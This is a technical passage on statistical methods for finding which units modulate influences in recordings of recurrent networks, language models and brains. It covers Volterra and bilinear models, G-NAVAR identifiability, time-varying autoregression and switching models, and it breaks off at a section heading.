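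An analyst can usually record any unit in a trained network, but it is hard to know which one to condition on. According to *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), finding every group of sources that acts jointly on a target is a combinatorial problem that typically cannot be solved in reasonable time. A common shortcut is to add one source at a time, keeping whichever helps most. This fails on the binary random-sign example because neither variable helps until the other is in the model, so the search adds neither. Kořenek and colleagues warn of the same failure for XOR. Testing all pairs avoids this but takes as many tests as trying every product. In an LSTM, the equations remove most of the search because each gate value multiplies one known cell.

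Token labels are easier to obtain than gate values, and Sun and Lu's word-based approximation of a GRU suggests that they may be good enough for small networks. But if a label marks only some of the steps that a modulator affects, the rest are still pooled with unaffected steps. In the toy language of the sentiment study, "not" reversed the next four tokens. Suppose such reversals affect 20% of steps, and the analyst separates only the 5% that come directly after "not". Those steps get the correct coefficient of −1. The remaining steps include the other reversed steps, which are 15% of the total, so their coefficient is $(0.80 - 0.15)/0.95 \approx 0.68$ instead of 1. The analyst would find the effect of "not" but conclude that it lasts for only one token.

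### Two explanations of the same recordings

Even with correct labels, a good fit in each context may not reveal what changes between contexts. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) studied recordings from monkeys that watched moving colored dots. A cue indicated whether the monkey should report the color or the direction of motion, so the context was known in every trial.

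They modeled the activity with a small set of hidden variables $x_t$ that follow

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,u_t ,$$

where $A$ describes the recurrent dynamics and $B$ describes how the color and motion inputs $u_t$ enter. They fitted both contexts together and allowed different parts to change. A model with the same $A$ and $B$ in both contexts did substantially worse than the others, which is good evidence that influences depended on context. But a model in which only $A$ changed and one in which only $B$ changed fitted about equally well. Letting both change brought no improvement.

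The two mechanisms are hard to distinguish because an input has a lasting effect only if it pushes activity in a direction that decays slowly. The brain could turn the relevant input toward those directions, or it could change which directions decay slowly. Either way, the relevant input accumulates and the irrelevant one fades. The changes in the inputs did not have to be large. In the model with a fixed $A$, the motion input was on average 38% weaker when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and the color input was 22% weaker.

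The experimenters had not recorded all the neurons at the same time, and the models had to infer the inputs from the activity. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues repeated the analysis on an artificial recurrent network trained on the same task, which did not have these limitations. Inputs entered this network in the same way in both contexts, so the model with changing inputs was wrong, yet it again fitted as well as the other. Some features of the fit, such as an unusually large number of hidden variables, suggested a problem, but an analyst who compared only prediction errors would have had no reason to reject the model.

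A brief disturbance clearly distinguished the two models in simulations. Many disturbances grew before fading in the model with changing recurrent dynamics, but they only decayed in the model with changing inputs. This experiment would be difficult in a monkey, but it takes just one extra run in an artificial network. Recording the network's inputs as well avoids much of the ambiguity.

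## Adding product terms

To split a recording by gate value, an analyst has to know which gate to use. The analyst can instead keep the recording whole and add products of past values to the regression. The coefficients stay constant, but one unit's influence can now change with another unit's value, and the analyst may be able to tell from the fit which other unit is responsible.

### The Volterra series

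A Volterra series expresses a system's output as a polynomial in past values of its inputs. For one target $y$ and recorded units $u_1,\dots,u_N$, it begins

$$\hat y_t = h_0 + \sum_{j,k} h_j(k)\,u_{j,t-k} + \sum_{j\le l}\,\sum_{k,k'} h_{jl}(k,k')\,u_{j,t-k}\,u_{l,t-k'} + \cdots$$

The first-order terms are those of a VAR. The second-order terms are squares and products of two past values, at the same or different lags. If a gate $g$ scales a source $x$ so that $y_t = g_{t-1}\,x_{t-3}$, the coefficient $h_{gx}(1,3)$ is 1 and all the others are 0. GVAR cannot represent this product directly.

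*Gradient Boosted Filters For Signal Processing* (2024) describes the series as a Taylor series with memory. Like a Taylor series, it can approximate smooth systems as closely as one likes but has trouble with jumps. The system being approximated must also have fading memory, which according to *Logical Signal Processing* (2020) means roughly that two inputs that differ only in the distant past produce nearly the same present output.

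The number of terms grows quickly with the model's order and number of lags, but an analyst can fit the model without writing them all out. Das, Movahedifar and Dickhaus (2023), in *On the closed-loop Volterra method for analyzing and forecasting time series*, do this when predicting a single series from its own past. They prove that, under certain conditions, the prediction error approaches the lowest possible value as the recording gets longer. However, a model can predict well and still identify the wrong modulator.

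### Where a second-order model misleads

Second-order terms are enough to model an LSTM's cell update, $c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$, because the update is a sum of two products. This holds if the recording includes the gates, candidates and cell states, and the regression can use the current values of the gates and the candidate.

Now suppose the analyst has recorded only the signal $a$ that enters the gate. The target is then

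$$\sigma(a)\,x = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac14 a\,x - \tfrac1{48}a^3 x + \cdots,$$

with terms of order 1, 2, 4 and so on. This expansion converges only while $|a| < \pi$, where the gate lies between about 0.04 and 0.96, so it cannot describe a gate that closes completely.

Least squares does better than the Taylor coefficients because it fits the whole range of the data. Let $a$ and $x$ be independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviations of 4 and 1. The best second-order model, $(0.5 + 0.091\,a)\,x$, explains 94% of the target's variance. But in the 8.5% of steps where $a$ is below about −5.5, the fitted gate is negative while the real gate is almost shut. An analyst could easily mistake a gate that closes for one that reverses an influence, as the word "not" does.

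Chains of gates raise the order further. Content written to an LSTM cell three steps ago contributes $i_{t-3}\,g_{t-3}\,f_{t-2}\,f_{t-1}\,f_t$ to the present cell state. This is a fifth-order term, and each further step adds a factor. Recording the cell state avoids these high-order terms, since $c_{t-1}$ already contains the earlier products.

Attention has no such shortcut. Linear attention multiplies a query, a key and a value, so its output is third-order in the token vectors. Softmax attention adds higher orders. The model also needs separate terms for every distance from which the head might copy. A head that retrieves by content also lacks fading memory within its context window, because changing one distant token can completely change its output.

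### Bilinear models in neuroscience

A bilinear model keeps only those second-order terms that multiply a variable of one kind by a variable of another. The best-known example is dynamic causal modelling (DCM), which neuroscientists use to infer connections between brain regions from fMRI scans. Its standard form, from *Dynamic causal modelling* (2003), is

$$\dot z = \Big(A + \sum_k u_k B^{(k)}\Big) z + C u .$$

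Here $z$ is the activity of the regions, $\dot z$ is its rate of change, and $u$ encodes the experimental conditions. $A$ holds the baseline connections, $B^{(k)}$ holds the change that condition $k$ makes to each connection, and $C$ holds the direct effects of the conditions on the regions. The matrix in parentheses is the Jacobian, so the matrices $B^{(k)}$ describe exactly how influence depends on $u$.

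*A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues, 2019) works through an experiment in which people judged the meaning of words and pictures. In one participant, a region of the left frontal cortex inhibited itself at a rate of 0.17 per second during pictures and 4.40 per second during words. By itself, the region's activity would halve in 4.08 seconds during pictures and 0.16 seconds during words, so the condition changed how long an influence lasted as well as its size. The software keeps these self-connections negative by multiplying a default rate by exponentials, so this part of the model is not strictly bilinear. The model explained only 19% of the variance in this participant's data, partly because it left out the control conditions and rest periods.

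In this model, the modulator is a condition that the experimenter controls, much like a token label in a language model. To let one region modulate another's connections, Stephan, Kasper and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear dynamic causal models for fMRI*, extended the matrix to

$$A + \sum_k u_k B^{(k)} + \sum_j z_j D^{(j)} .$$

They applied this to scans of people paying attention to moving patterns. In the best-fitting model, activity in the posterior parietal cortex gated the connection from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to V5, an area that responds to motion. However, most applications set $D$ to zero, as Arand, Scheller and colleagues (2015) note in *Assessing parameter identifiability for dynamic causal modeling of fMRI data*.

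The gating term in the equation for V5 is a constant times $z_{\text{parietal}}\,z_{\text{V1}}$. As with GVAR, the data alone therefore cannot show which region is the source and which is the modulator. Assigning these roles must rely on anatomy or some other assumption.

### What neural Granger methods detect

An analyst can let a neural network learn the function instead of choosing a polynomial order. Tank and colleagues train a separate network for each target, with the past of every series as input. A penalty pushes all the first-layer weights from a given source toward zero together. If they reach zero, that source has no influence on the target in the fitted model. A variant of the penalty also drops the longest lags first and so selects a maximum lag for each source.

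This variant makes the initial choice of lags less important. On simulated Lorenz 96 data, raising the maximum lag from 5 to 20 lowered the score for finding the true links only from 94.5 to 94.3, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With the ordinary penalty, the score fell from 89.2 to 84.2.

Unlike the additive models of Bussmann and colleagues, these networks can learn products between sources. In Lorenz 96, the rate of change of $x_i$ includes the term $(x_{i+1} - x_{i-2})\,x_{i-1}$. But the resulting graph shows only that $x_{i+1}$, $x_{i-2}$ and $x_{i-1}$ all influence $x_i$, without distinguishing a source from its modulator. Tank and colleagues did not evaluate whether the networks had learned which variable modulates which.

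The graph also does not show when a link is active. Tank and colleagues analyzed motion-capture recordings of people doing jumping jacks, squats, punches and running in place. They had too little data on any one movement, so they fitted all of them together. They found links in both directions between the knees, which makes sense for running, but the graph cannot show whether those links also exist during squats. Later work such as *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) studies a single network that models all the series jointly, but its goal is also to find which series influence which.

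### G-NAVAR

Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, ask when an analyst can trust a model that names the modulators. They add gates to Bussmann and colleagues' additive model, NAVAR, and call the result G-NAVAR:

$$\hat y_{t,i} = \beta_i + \sum_j f_{ij}(y_j^-)\prod_{k\in M_{ij}} g_{ijk}(y_k^-) .$$

Here $y_j^-$ stands for the last $K$ values of unit $j$. The base function $f_{ij}$ is the contribution of source $j$ to target $i$ before gating, and $M_{ij}$ is the set of units that modulate it. Each gate $g_{ijk}$ is the exponential of a small neural network's output, which makes it positive. Gates have an average of 1, because otherwise doubling a gate and halving the base function would give the same product. A penalty during training pulls each gate toward the constant 1, which removes unnecessary modulators.

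A positive gate can strengthen or weaken a source's contribution but cannot reverse its sign, so a single gated contribution cannot represent the random-sign example or the effect of "not".

### When the data determine the modulators

Two G-NAVAR models can make identical predictions on the recorded data and still name different modulators. The main theorem of Kuskova and colleagues gives conditions that rule this out, given unlimited data:

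- No part of one source's contribution can pass for part of another's. This holds if all the units are independent of one another and no unit appears in the contributions of two sources.
- The support is rich, which means that the data cover every combination of the values that a source and its modulators take.
- The functions are continuous, and no base function is zero over a whole region of its source's values.

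The proof subtracts one model from the other. By the first condition, each source's contribution must be the same in both. When a source is held at a value where its base function is not zero, the product of its gates must therefore agree between the models up to a constant factor, so the differences between the two models' log gates add up to a constant. Because the support is rich, a single modulator can vary while the others stay fixed, so each difference must be constant on its own. Since every gate averages 1, each difference is zero.

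The update of an LSTM cell roughly fits this theorem if we treat the old content and the candidate as the sources, since each has its own gate. In a GRU, they share the update gate. When two sources share a modulator, one can add any function of that modulator to one contribution and subtract it from the other without changing the sum. Kuskova and colleagues extend the theorem to shared modulators under further assumptions, but not to a unit that is a source in one term and a modulator in another. Hidden units in LSTMs and GRUs have both roles because they feed both the candidates and the gates.

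To identify which units modulate an influence, the data must include varied combinations of the candidate modulators' values. Suppose two candidates are always equal, $y_k = y_l$, and their gates are $e^{a y_k}$ and $e^{b y_l}$. The product of the gates is then $e^{(a+b)y_k}$, so only the sum $a+b$ affects the predictions. With a sum of 1, the choices $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ for $(a,b)$ fit equally well, apart from a constant that the base function absorbs, yet they attribute the modulation to unit $k$, to unit $l$ and to both, respectively. Their predictions differ only when the two units differ, which never happens in the recording, so a longer recording of the same kind cannot show which choice is correct.

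The order of an interaction can be ambiguous. If $x_3$ always equals $x_1$, the three-way product $x_1x_2x_3$ is the same as $x_1^2x_2$, which involves only two variables.

### A test with known modulators

Kuskova and colleagues tested G-NAVAR on a simulated system with one target and four independent variables. Two of the four were sources, and each of the others modulated one source. They trained the model from five random starting points, or seeds, at each recording length and checked whether it picked the correct modulator for both sources.

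| Recorded steps | Runs with both modulators correct |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 5 |
| 5,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 25,000 | 5 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

The model learned the shapes of the gates less well. From the shortest recording to the longest, the error in one gate's shape fell from 0.29 to 0.15, but the error in the other gate's shape fell only from 0.31 to 0.27.

With 100,000 steps, the squared error on new data was 0.0102, close to the noise variance of 0.01. An additive model without gates, which can account for a gate's average but not its variation, had an error of 0.1716, 16.8 times as high. The additive model had only a quarter as many parameters, but its errors on training data and new data were nearly the same, so it was not overfitting.

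A more general pairwise model, which adds up a free-form function of every variable and of every pair of variables, did at least as well as G-NAVAR. Over three recording lengths and five seeds, the pairwise model found the true interactions in all 15 runs, while G-NAVAR found them in 12. Their prediction errors were nearly equal. G-NAVAR's three failures all came from the same seed, which failed even with 100,000 steps. The perfect scores in the table therefore depend partly on which seeds were used.

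Kuskova and colleagues argue that G-NAVAR's advantage is the theorem, since they have no such guarantee for the pairwise model. G-NAVAR also gives the two variables in a pair different roles, whereas the pairwise model shows only that they interact. But positive gates cannot always determine which variable has which role. If the source's contribution is also always positive, as it may be for a learned feature that is never negative, the source and the modulator can be swapped in the product. The theorem avoids this case only by excluding it in its first condition.

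### Effective rank and the two-seed check

An analyst can check part of the support condition before fitting anything. Kuskova and colleagues take the covariance matrix of the candidate modulators' past values, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, and compute the effective rank

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

The participation ratio is a continuous measure of how many directions the data vary in. For two units with equal variance, one lag and correlation $\rho$, it equals $2/(1+\rho^2)$. This gives 2 for uncorrelated units, about 1.1 at a correlation of 0.9, and 1 for identical units.

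The simulation used two modulators with two lags each, so the effective rank could be at most 4. The effective rank fell from 3.00 to 1.54 as the correlation between the modulators rose from 0 to 1. Recovery was erratic at moderate correlations and succeeded in 0 of 10 runs at correlations of 0.99 and 1.

Kuskova and colleagues point out that effective rank measures only linear relations, so a high value does not guarantee rich support. For example, if one modulator is the square of another that varies symmetrically around zero, the two are uncorrelated, but their joint values all lie on a curve. Effective rank can also be low when support is rich. Two independent units with variances of 100 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.02, so the analyst should first rescale all units to the same variance.

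For the second check, after fitting the model, the analyst trains it again from a different seed and compares the modulators from the two fits. Disagreement is a reason to distrust the modulators, but agreement is weaker evidence because both fits can make the same mistake, for example when the true modulator is missing from the candidates or the interaction has a higher order than the model allows.

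Two fits are rather few, because if one seed in five fails, as in the comparison with the pairwise model, they will disagree about a third of the time even when the data determine the modulators. The check is also useless for product regressions with a squared penalty on the coefficients, such as the one Das and colleagues use, because these have a single best solution that does not depend on a seed. If two modulators are identical, every fit assigns half of the effect to each.

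Kuskova and colleagues also tried both checks on real data, where nobody knows the true modulators for certain. In air-quality records from four sites in Beijing, the effective rank was above 4, and the model ranked temperature as the main modulator of the link from nitrogen dioxide to ozone at every site, in line with textbook chemistry. In data on national economies, the effective rank was also high, but the two seeds produced different modulators. For the volatility of eight stock indices, the effective rank was below 2 and the results from the two seeds matched only 44% of the time. Yet each volatility fit scored its top modulator 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the runner-up, so a clear winner in a single fit is not evidence that the modulator is real.

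### Why activations are a hard case

Kuskova and colleagues did not test recordings of neural networks, so it is only an inference that trained networks will often violate the support condition. One reason is that many units respond to the same input and therefore correlate. For $m$ units with equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, the effective rank at one lag is

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho^2} .$$

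With 100 units and a correlation of 0.5, this is only 3.9, and adding units can never raise it above 4. In the sentiment GRU, the states that followed modifier words varied almost entirely in two directions, so there may be no definite answer to which individual unit modulates the next word.

Networks are also deterministic, so a gate is an exact function of the hidden units and the input. If the candidates include the gate and everything that determines it, their joint values lie on a surface instead of filling a region. The support condition then fails exactly, even if the correlations are low.

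When the effective rank is low, Kuskova and colleagues suggest dropping redundant candidates. For a network, this could mean using either the gate or its inputs, but not both, or replacing many correlated units with a few directions in the activations. Simply choosing the largest components is not a reliable way to pick these directions, since they missed the sentiment GRU's modulators. Anyone who can run the network has the simpler option of changing one candidate while holding the others fixed, which creates the combinations missing from the recording.

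## Fitting a separate linear model for each window, position or input

A model with product terms can identify a modulator only if the analyst recorded it. Time-varying autoregression does not need to know what changes an influence, because it lets every coefficient change from one step to the next:

$$y_t = A_t\, y_{t-1} + e_t .$$

With $N$ units, each target then has $N$ unknown coefficients at every step but only one observed value, so a single step cannot determine them. The analyst has to add data from nearby steps in the same recording or from other runs of the network.

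### Choosing a window

The simplest method slides a window along the recording and fits an ordinary VAR inside it. *A Tutorial on Estimating Time-Varying Vector Autoregressive Models* (Haslbeck, Bringmann and Waldorp, 2017) describes a smoother version, which fits a model at a chosen step $t$ and gives nearby steps more weight. This is the earlier gate-weighted regression, except that the weights depend on position in the recording instead of the gate's value. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance from $t$.

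As with ranges of gate values, a wider window makes the estimate less noisy but more biased. Suppose a single source is always $+1$ or $-1$, the noise has variance 1, and the coefficient drifts at each step by a random amount with standard deviation 0.01. In a window of $M$ steps centered on $t$, the typical error is $1/\sqrt M$ from noise and about $0.01\sqrt{M/12}$ from drift.

| Window (steps) | Error from noise | Error from drift | Combined |
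|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 350 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the coefficient drifts ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 35 steps and the combined error rises to 0.24.

The best width therefore depends on how smoothly the coefficients change, which the analyst rarely knows. Nishi (2024), in *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression*, shows that a common rule, setting the bandwidth to a fraction $T^{-1/5}$ of a recording of $T$ steps, works only for very smooth changes. Coefficients that follow a random walk need a fraction of about $T^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 steps and no further scaling, the first fraction gives 1,585 steps on either side and the second gives 100. The analyst can choose a bandwidth by cross-validation,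 which means leaving out some steps, predicting them with several bandwidths, and keeping the one with the smallest error.

### Tracking coefficients with a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter builds the random walk into the model. It assumes that each coefficient equals its previous value plus a small random change, and it corrects its estimate after every step. For one source $x$ and one target $y$, the correction is

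$$\hat a_t = \hat a_{t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - \hat a_{t-1}x_{t-1}).$$

The gain $K_t$ is large when the current estimate is uncertain and small when the data are noisy. In the example above, the gain settles at about 0.01. If the true coefficient jumped from 0 to 1, the filter's estimate would take about 69 steps to reach 0.5. A higher gain would shorten the delay but let more noise into the estimate.

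*Modeling time-varying brain networks with a self-tuning optimized Kalman filter* (Pascucci, Rubega and Plomp, 2020) illustrates this with two simulated brain signals, one of which briefly influences the other. The standard filter tracked the influence poorly when its adaptation speed was set very low, and its estimates fluctuated wildly when the speed was set very high. The paper's own filter, STOK, adjusts its speed automatically, reducing the weight of old data faster when earlier fits stop predicting new data well. In more realistic simulations, STOK outperformed the standard filter even for connections that lasted only 25 milliseconds. *Structure supports function* adds known anatomical connections to STOK as prior information. In a trained network, the architecture could provide this information by ruling out connections that do not exist.

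### Sharing structure between windows

Harris, Aravkin and colleagues (2019), in *Time-varying Autoregression with Low Rank Tensors*, reduce the number of coefficients by assuming that the matrices in different windows have common parts. The matrix for window $k$ is

$$A_k = U\, D_k\, V^\top ,$$

where $U$ and $V$ have $R$ columns each and stay the same throughout the recording. Only the $R$ diagonal entries of $D_k$ change. Each component takes one fixed combination of source units and adds to one fixed combination of targets, with a strength that varies between windows. For $T$ windows, this reduces the number of coefficients from $N^2T$ to $(2N+T)R$. Harris and colleagues applied the method to ocean temperatures at 1,259 locations in 171 windows of nine weeks. Separate matrices would have needed about 271 million coefficients, while the shared form needs 2,689 per component.

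A penalty on changes between windows can favor either smooth paths or long constant stretches with occasional jumps. In a simulation of ten series whose dynamics switched once, the jump-favoring version found the correct number of components and located the switch to within one 20-step window. In another simulation, where the dynamics changed smoothly over about 30 steps, the smooth version worked even with one-step windows, because the penalty tied neighboring windows together. *Discovering Dynamic Patterns from Spatiotemporal Data with Time-Varying Low-Rank Autoregression* (2022) extends the approach to several lags, with separate coefficients at every step.

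The shared form resembles a gated network, in which the weights are fixed and only the gates change. If one gate scales everything that reaches a target, then $A_t = \operatorname{diag}(g_t)\,W$, which has the form above with $R=N$. Fitting this model to single steps would be useless without a penalty, because each target has a free gate value at every step and almost any weights $W$ can therefore reproduce the data exactly. The method needs either gates that stay constant for several steps or a few gates that each control many units. An attention weight is a gate of the second kind, because it scales a whole matrix at once.

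### Gates that change at every token

All of these methods rely on coefficients that change slowly or only occasionally. A single jump does limited harm, because the estimates go wrong near the jump and most steps are far from it. In simulations with ten variables, Haslbeck and colleagues found that time-varying fits needed about 69 steps to beat a constant model when a coefficient jumped once, and somewhere between 155 and 352 steps when it changed gradually.

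A gate in a trained network can jump at every token. In the one-source example, suppose the coefficient is 1 when a gate is open and 0 when it is shut, and the gate takes either state at random at each step. A 50-step window then gives an estimate near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A constant coefficient of 0.5 would give almost the same result, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Cross-validation then favors the widest window, because neighboring steps contain no information about the gate's current state. The analyst ends up with the pooled fit, and the coefficients appear constant.

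Gates that persist are easier to track, but only if they outlast the window. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the number units held their content for one to five words in the test sentences, but a one-lag model of 100 units needs windows of at least 100 steps unless it shares structure or uses a penalty.

Fitting a separate model to each stretch between jumps requires finding the jumps first. In Nishi's simulations, standard tests for breaks often found too many or too few when the coefficients also drifted. If the gates return to a few recurring settings, a switching model can combine steps that have the same setting, even if they are far apart.

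Haslbeck and colleagues point out that time-varying estimates improve with denser measurements, not with longer recordings. For example, extra measurements from February don't help estimate how a person's moods interacted in January. A psychologist can ask the person more often, but a language model's measurements can't be made denser in this way because it has no activations between two successive tokens.

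### Aligning many runs on an event

A trained network offers a way around this problem, because an analyst can run it on as many inputs as needed. Suppose something happens at step 0 in every run, such as the word "not". The analyst can then estimate the coefficients at step $t$ from that step alone, using all $n$ runs:

$$\hat A_t = \Big(\sum_{r=1}^{n} y_t^{(r)} y_{t-1}^{(r)\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{n} y_{t-1}^{(r)} y_{t-1}^{(r)\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

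Before fitting each step's model, the analyst subtracts each unit's average across runs at that step. The coefficients can change completely from one token to the next because each step's estimate uses no data from neighboring steps.

Neuroscientists combine repeated trials in a similar way, and STOK was designed for such data. Pascucci and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least ten trials per parameter. For 100 units and one lag, each target has 100 coefficients, so the rule would require 1,000 runs. That would be demanding with an animal but takes little effort with a network. The inputs have to differ because the network is deterministic, so the analyst could keep the event and vary the surrounding words.

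The event must also occur at the same step in every run. Pascucci and colleagues assume this and recommend realigning trials when the timing varies. Aligning texts by token position can undo the benefit entirely. Suppose an influence has a coefficient of −1 in the four steps after "not" and 1 at all other steps. If "not" is equally likely to occur at any of the first 20 positions, then at positions 5 to 20 the influence is reversed in a fifth of the texts. The estimate at each of these positions is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so the influence looks constant. Aligning the same texts on "not" gives −1 for the four steps after it and 1 otherwise.

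Sentences with two important events are harder to align. If the analyst aligns them on the subject, the verb still occurs at different steps, and vice versa. The analyst can use templates that give every sentence the same structure, but the results may then apply only to those templates. Haklay and colleagues handle varying sentences by dividing them into meaningful spans. They give a language model a set of examples, with important tokens marked, and ask for a division that works for all of them and preserves the order of the text. They use the spans to trace circuits, but an analyst could also use them to align activations, with one vector per span. Lags would then be measured in spans instead of tokens.

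Alignment removes only the variation that the event explains. If, at the same step after "not", a gate is open in half the runs and shut in the other half, the estimate again averages the two cases.

### One operator per sentence

Several recent studies fit linear models to language models using dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a method from fluid mechanics. DMD fits the one-lag model $h_{t+1} = A h_t$, usually after reducing the data to a few directions. It then computes the eigenvectors of $A$, called modes, and their eigenvalues, which describe how fast each mode grows, decays or oscillates. The justification comes from Koopman theory, which represents a nonlinear system as a linear one by tracking functions of its state instead of the state itself. The linear system generally has infinitely many dimensions, and DMD approximates it with a finite matrix.

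In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) fit a separate operator to the tokens of each input sentence, at one chosen layer. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to classify the sentiment of product reviews and to detect hateful posts and fake news. They scored each token by how far it moved the activations along the sentence's five leading modes. Higher-order DMD, a VAR with several lags, worked better for sentiment, while one lag was enough for the other two tasks.

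One evaluation compared DMDIntel's scores with GPT-4.1's ranking of the words that mattered most for each label. The share of these words that DMDIntel recovered ranged from 2 percentage points below to 7 points above the share recovered by principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores token order. Modeling the dynamics thus added little, even with the best of four DMD variants chosen for each task. A more direct test hid the highest-scoring tokens from the classifier. Hiding DMDIntel's tokens caused the largest drop in accuracy in two of nine comparisons with PCA and a gradient-based method, and the smallest drop in four.

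The study also reports that the fitted operators reproduced the activations with an error of 6 to 13%, and presents this as evidence that the linear approximation is accurate. But the sentences had at most 100 tokens, while each activation vector has thousands of entries. If the vectors in a sentence are linearly independent, some matrix $A$ can reproduce every transition exactly, even if the vectors are random. A low error on the fitted sentence is therefore almost no evidence that the model's dynamics are linear.

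The operator can differ between sentences but stays fixed within each one, so it averages over any gate that opens or closes partway through a sentence. Its coefficients link units in the same layer one token apart, and such links cannot be direct connections.

*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) pools much more data into each model. It fits one operator to accurate responses and another to hallucinated ones, again along tokens, and passes each new response through both. Because it uses embeddings of the text rather than the language model's own activations, it describes differences between responses, not influences between units.

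### One operator per topic

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, treat depth as time and fit one operator per topic. The topics are the 57 subjects of MMLU, a standard exam for language models, with 100 prompts each. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so each topic's operator, a single matrix, has to fit 3,600 layer-to-layer transitions.

On average, the matrix predicted the next layer's activations with an error of 18%. It explained about 99% of the variance for most layers, but almost nothing at the first transition and 73% at the last. This fit does not settle the earlier objection that layers have different weights and so should not share coefficients. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so copying the previous layer's activations is already a good prediction. On five of the subjects, copying had an error of 24.5%, compared with 19.0% for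 the fitted matrix. The changes between layers also differ with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that they grow fastest in the last third of the network.

Kayal and Dashti then compared topics by the directions of their 50 strongest modes. A topic's nearest neighbor belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. When they split each topic's prompts in half and fitted the halves separately, the two halves matched each other for 97% of the topics. Results were similar in seven models.

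These results show that the modes identify topics, but not that the model transforms different topics differently. DMD builds its modes from the recorded activations, so topics whose activations lie in different directions will have different modes even if the network applies the same matrix to all of them. The study did not test whether a topic's average activation, or its main directions of variation, would identify it equally well.

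Kayal and Dashti present their operator as an average over a topic, in contrast to the Jacobian at a single input. The operator can vary between topics but averages over both prompts and layers. The averaging over layers is avoidable because layer 10 is the same layer in every run. An analyst could fit a separate matrix for each layer transition across thousands of prompts, without assuming that neighboring layers behave alike. Each matrix would still average over prompts, including any differences in what the attention heads retrieve.

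## Models that switch between regimes

A switching model consists of a small number of linear models, one per regime, and an estimate of which one applied at each step. Unlike separate fits to each window or step, it takes advantage of gates that return to the same few settings. The analyst doesn't need to know the gates' settings or when they changed.

### The switching autoregression

Let $k_t$ be the regime at step $t$, an unrecorded number from 1 to $K$. With one lag, a switching autoregression is

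$$y_t = A_{k_t}\, y_{t-1} + b_{k_t} + e_t , \qquad P(k_t = j \mid k_{t-1} = i) = T_{ij} .$$

Each regime has its own coefficients, offsets and noise variance. The probabilities $T_{ij}$ of moving from regime $i$ to regime $j$ form the transition matrix. If $T_{ii} = 0.9$, regime $i$ lasts ten steps on average.

A switching linear dynamical system applies the same rule to a hidden vector and treats the recorded units as a noisy linear function of that vector. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) describes the autoregression as the special case in which the analyst observes the vector directly. The autoregression is usually adequate for activations, which have almost no measurement noise. The hidden-vector model is more useful when the recording leaves out many units.

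In the random-sign example, $y_t = s_t\,x_{t-1}$, a linear fit detects no relationship unless the analyst has recorded the sign. A switching model with two regimes can fit the data without that record, because every point lies on either $y = x$ or $y = -x$. However, it infers each sign from the target itself, so it can describe past steps but cannot predict the next one.

One regime label covers all the recorded units, which is a serious limitation for gated networks. Ten gates that open and shut independently have 1,024 possible combinations of settings, and each would need its own coefficient matrix. The attention head that copies from one of 50 distances would need 50 regimes. Switching models therefore suit recordings of a few units, or networks in which many gates change together.

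### Estimation by expectation-maximization

If the analyst knew the regimes, a separate regression for each would give the coefficients. If the analyst knew the coefficients, the prediction errors would indicate which regime probably applied at each step. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Choose $K$ and initial values for the coefficients, noise variances and transition probabilities.
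2. Go forward through the recording. At each step, pass the previous regime weights through the transition matrix and multiply each by the probability density $p_j$ that regime $j$ gives to the new value: $\alpha_t(j) = p_j(y_t \mid y_{t-1}) \sum_i \alpha_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}$.
3. Go backward to collect the evidence from later steps: $\beta_t(i) = \sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(y_{t+1} \mid y_t)\,\beta_{t+1}(j)$.
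4. Multiply $\alpha_t(k)$ by $\beta_t(k)$ and rescale so that the results sum to 1 at each step. This gives $\gamma_t(k)$, the probability of regime $k$ at step $t$ given the whole recording.
5. Refit each regime by least squares, weighting every step by $\gamma_t(k)$. Set $T_{ij}$ to the expected number of moves from $i$ to $j$, divided by the expected number of steps spent in $i$.
6. Repeat from the second step until the likelihood of the recording stops rising.

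The refit is the gate-weighted regression from earlier, with a probability in place of the distance between gate values.

For example, suppose the coefficient is $+1$ in one regime and $-1$ in the other, with noise of variance 1. At one step the source is 1 and the target is 0.8. The first regime's prediction is off by 0.2 and the second's by 1.8, so the first regime is $e^{(1.8^2-0.2^2)/2} \approx 5$ times as likely, which gives it a probability of 83%. If the previous step certainly belonged to the first regime and regimes persist with probability 0.9, the probability rises to 98%. Persistence helps because many steps are ambiguous on their own. If the source also has variance 1 and the regime changes at random at every step, even an analyst who knows both coefficients will assign a quarter of the steps to the wrong regime.

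EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a poor solution. If all regimes start with identical values, they fit the data equally well, and every refit returns the pooled coefficients for all of them. Analysts therefore try several starting points. They often choose $K$ with BIC.

### Switches that depend on the state

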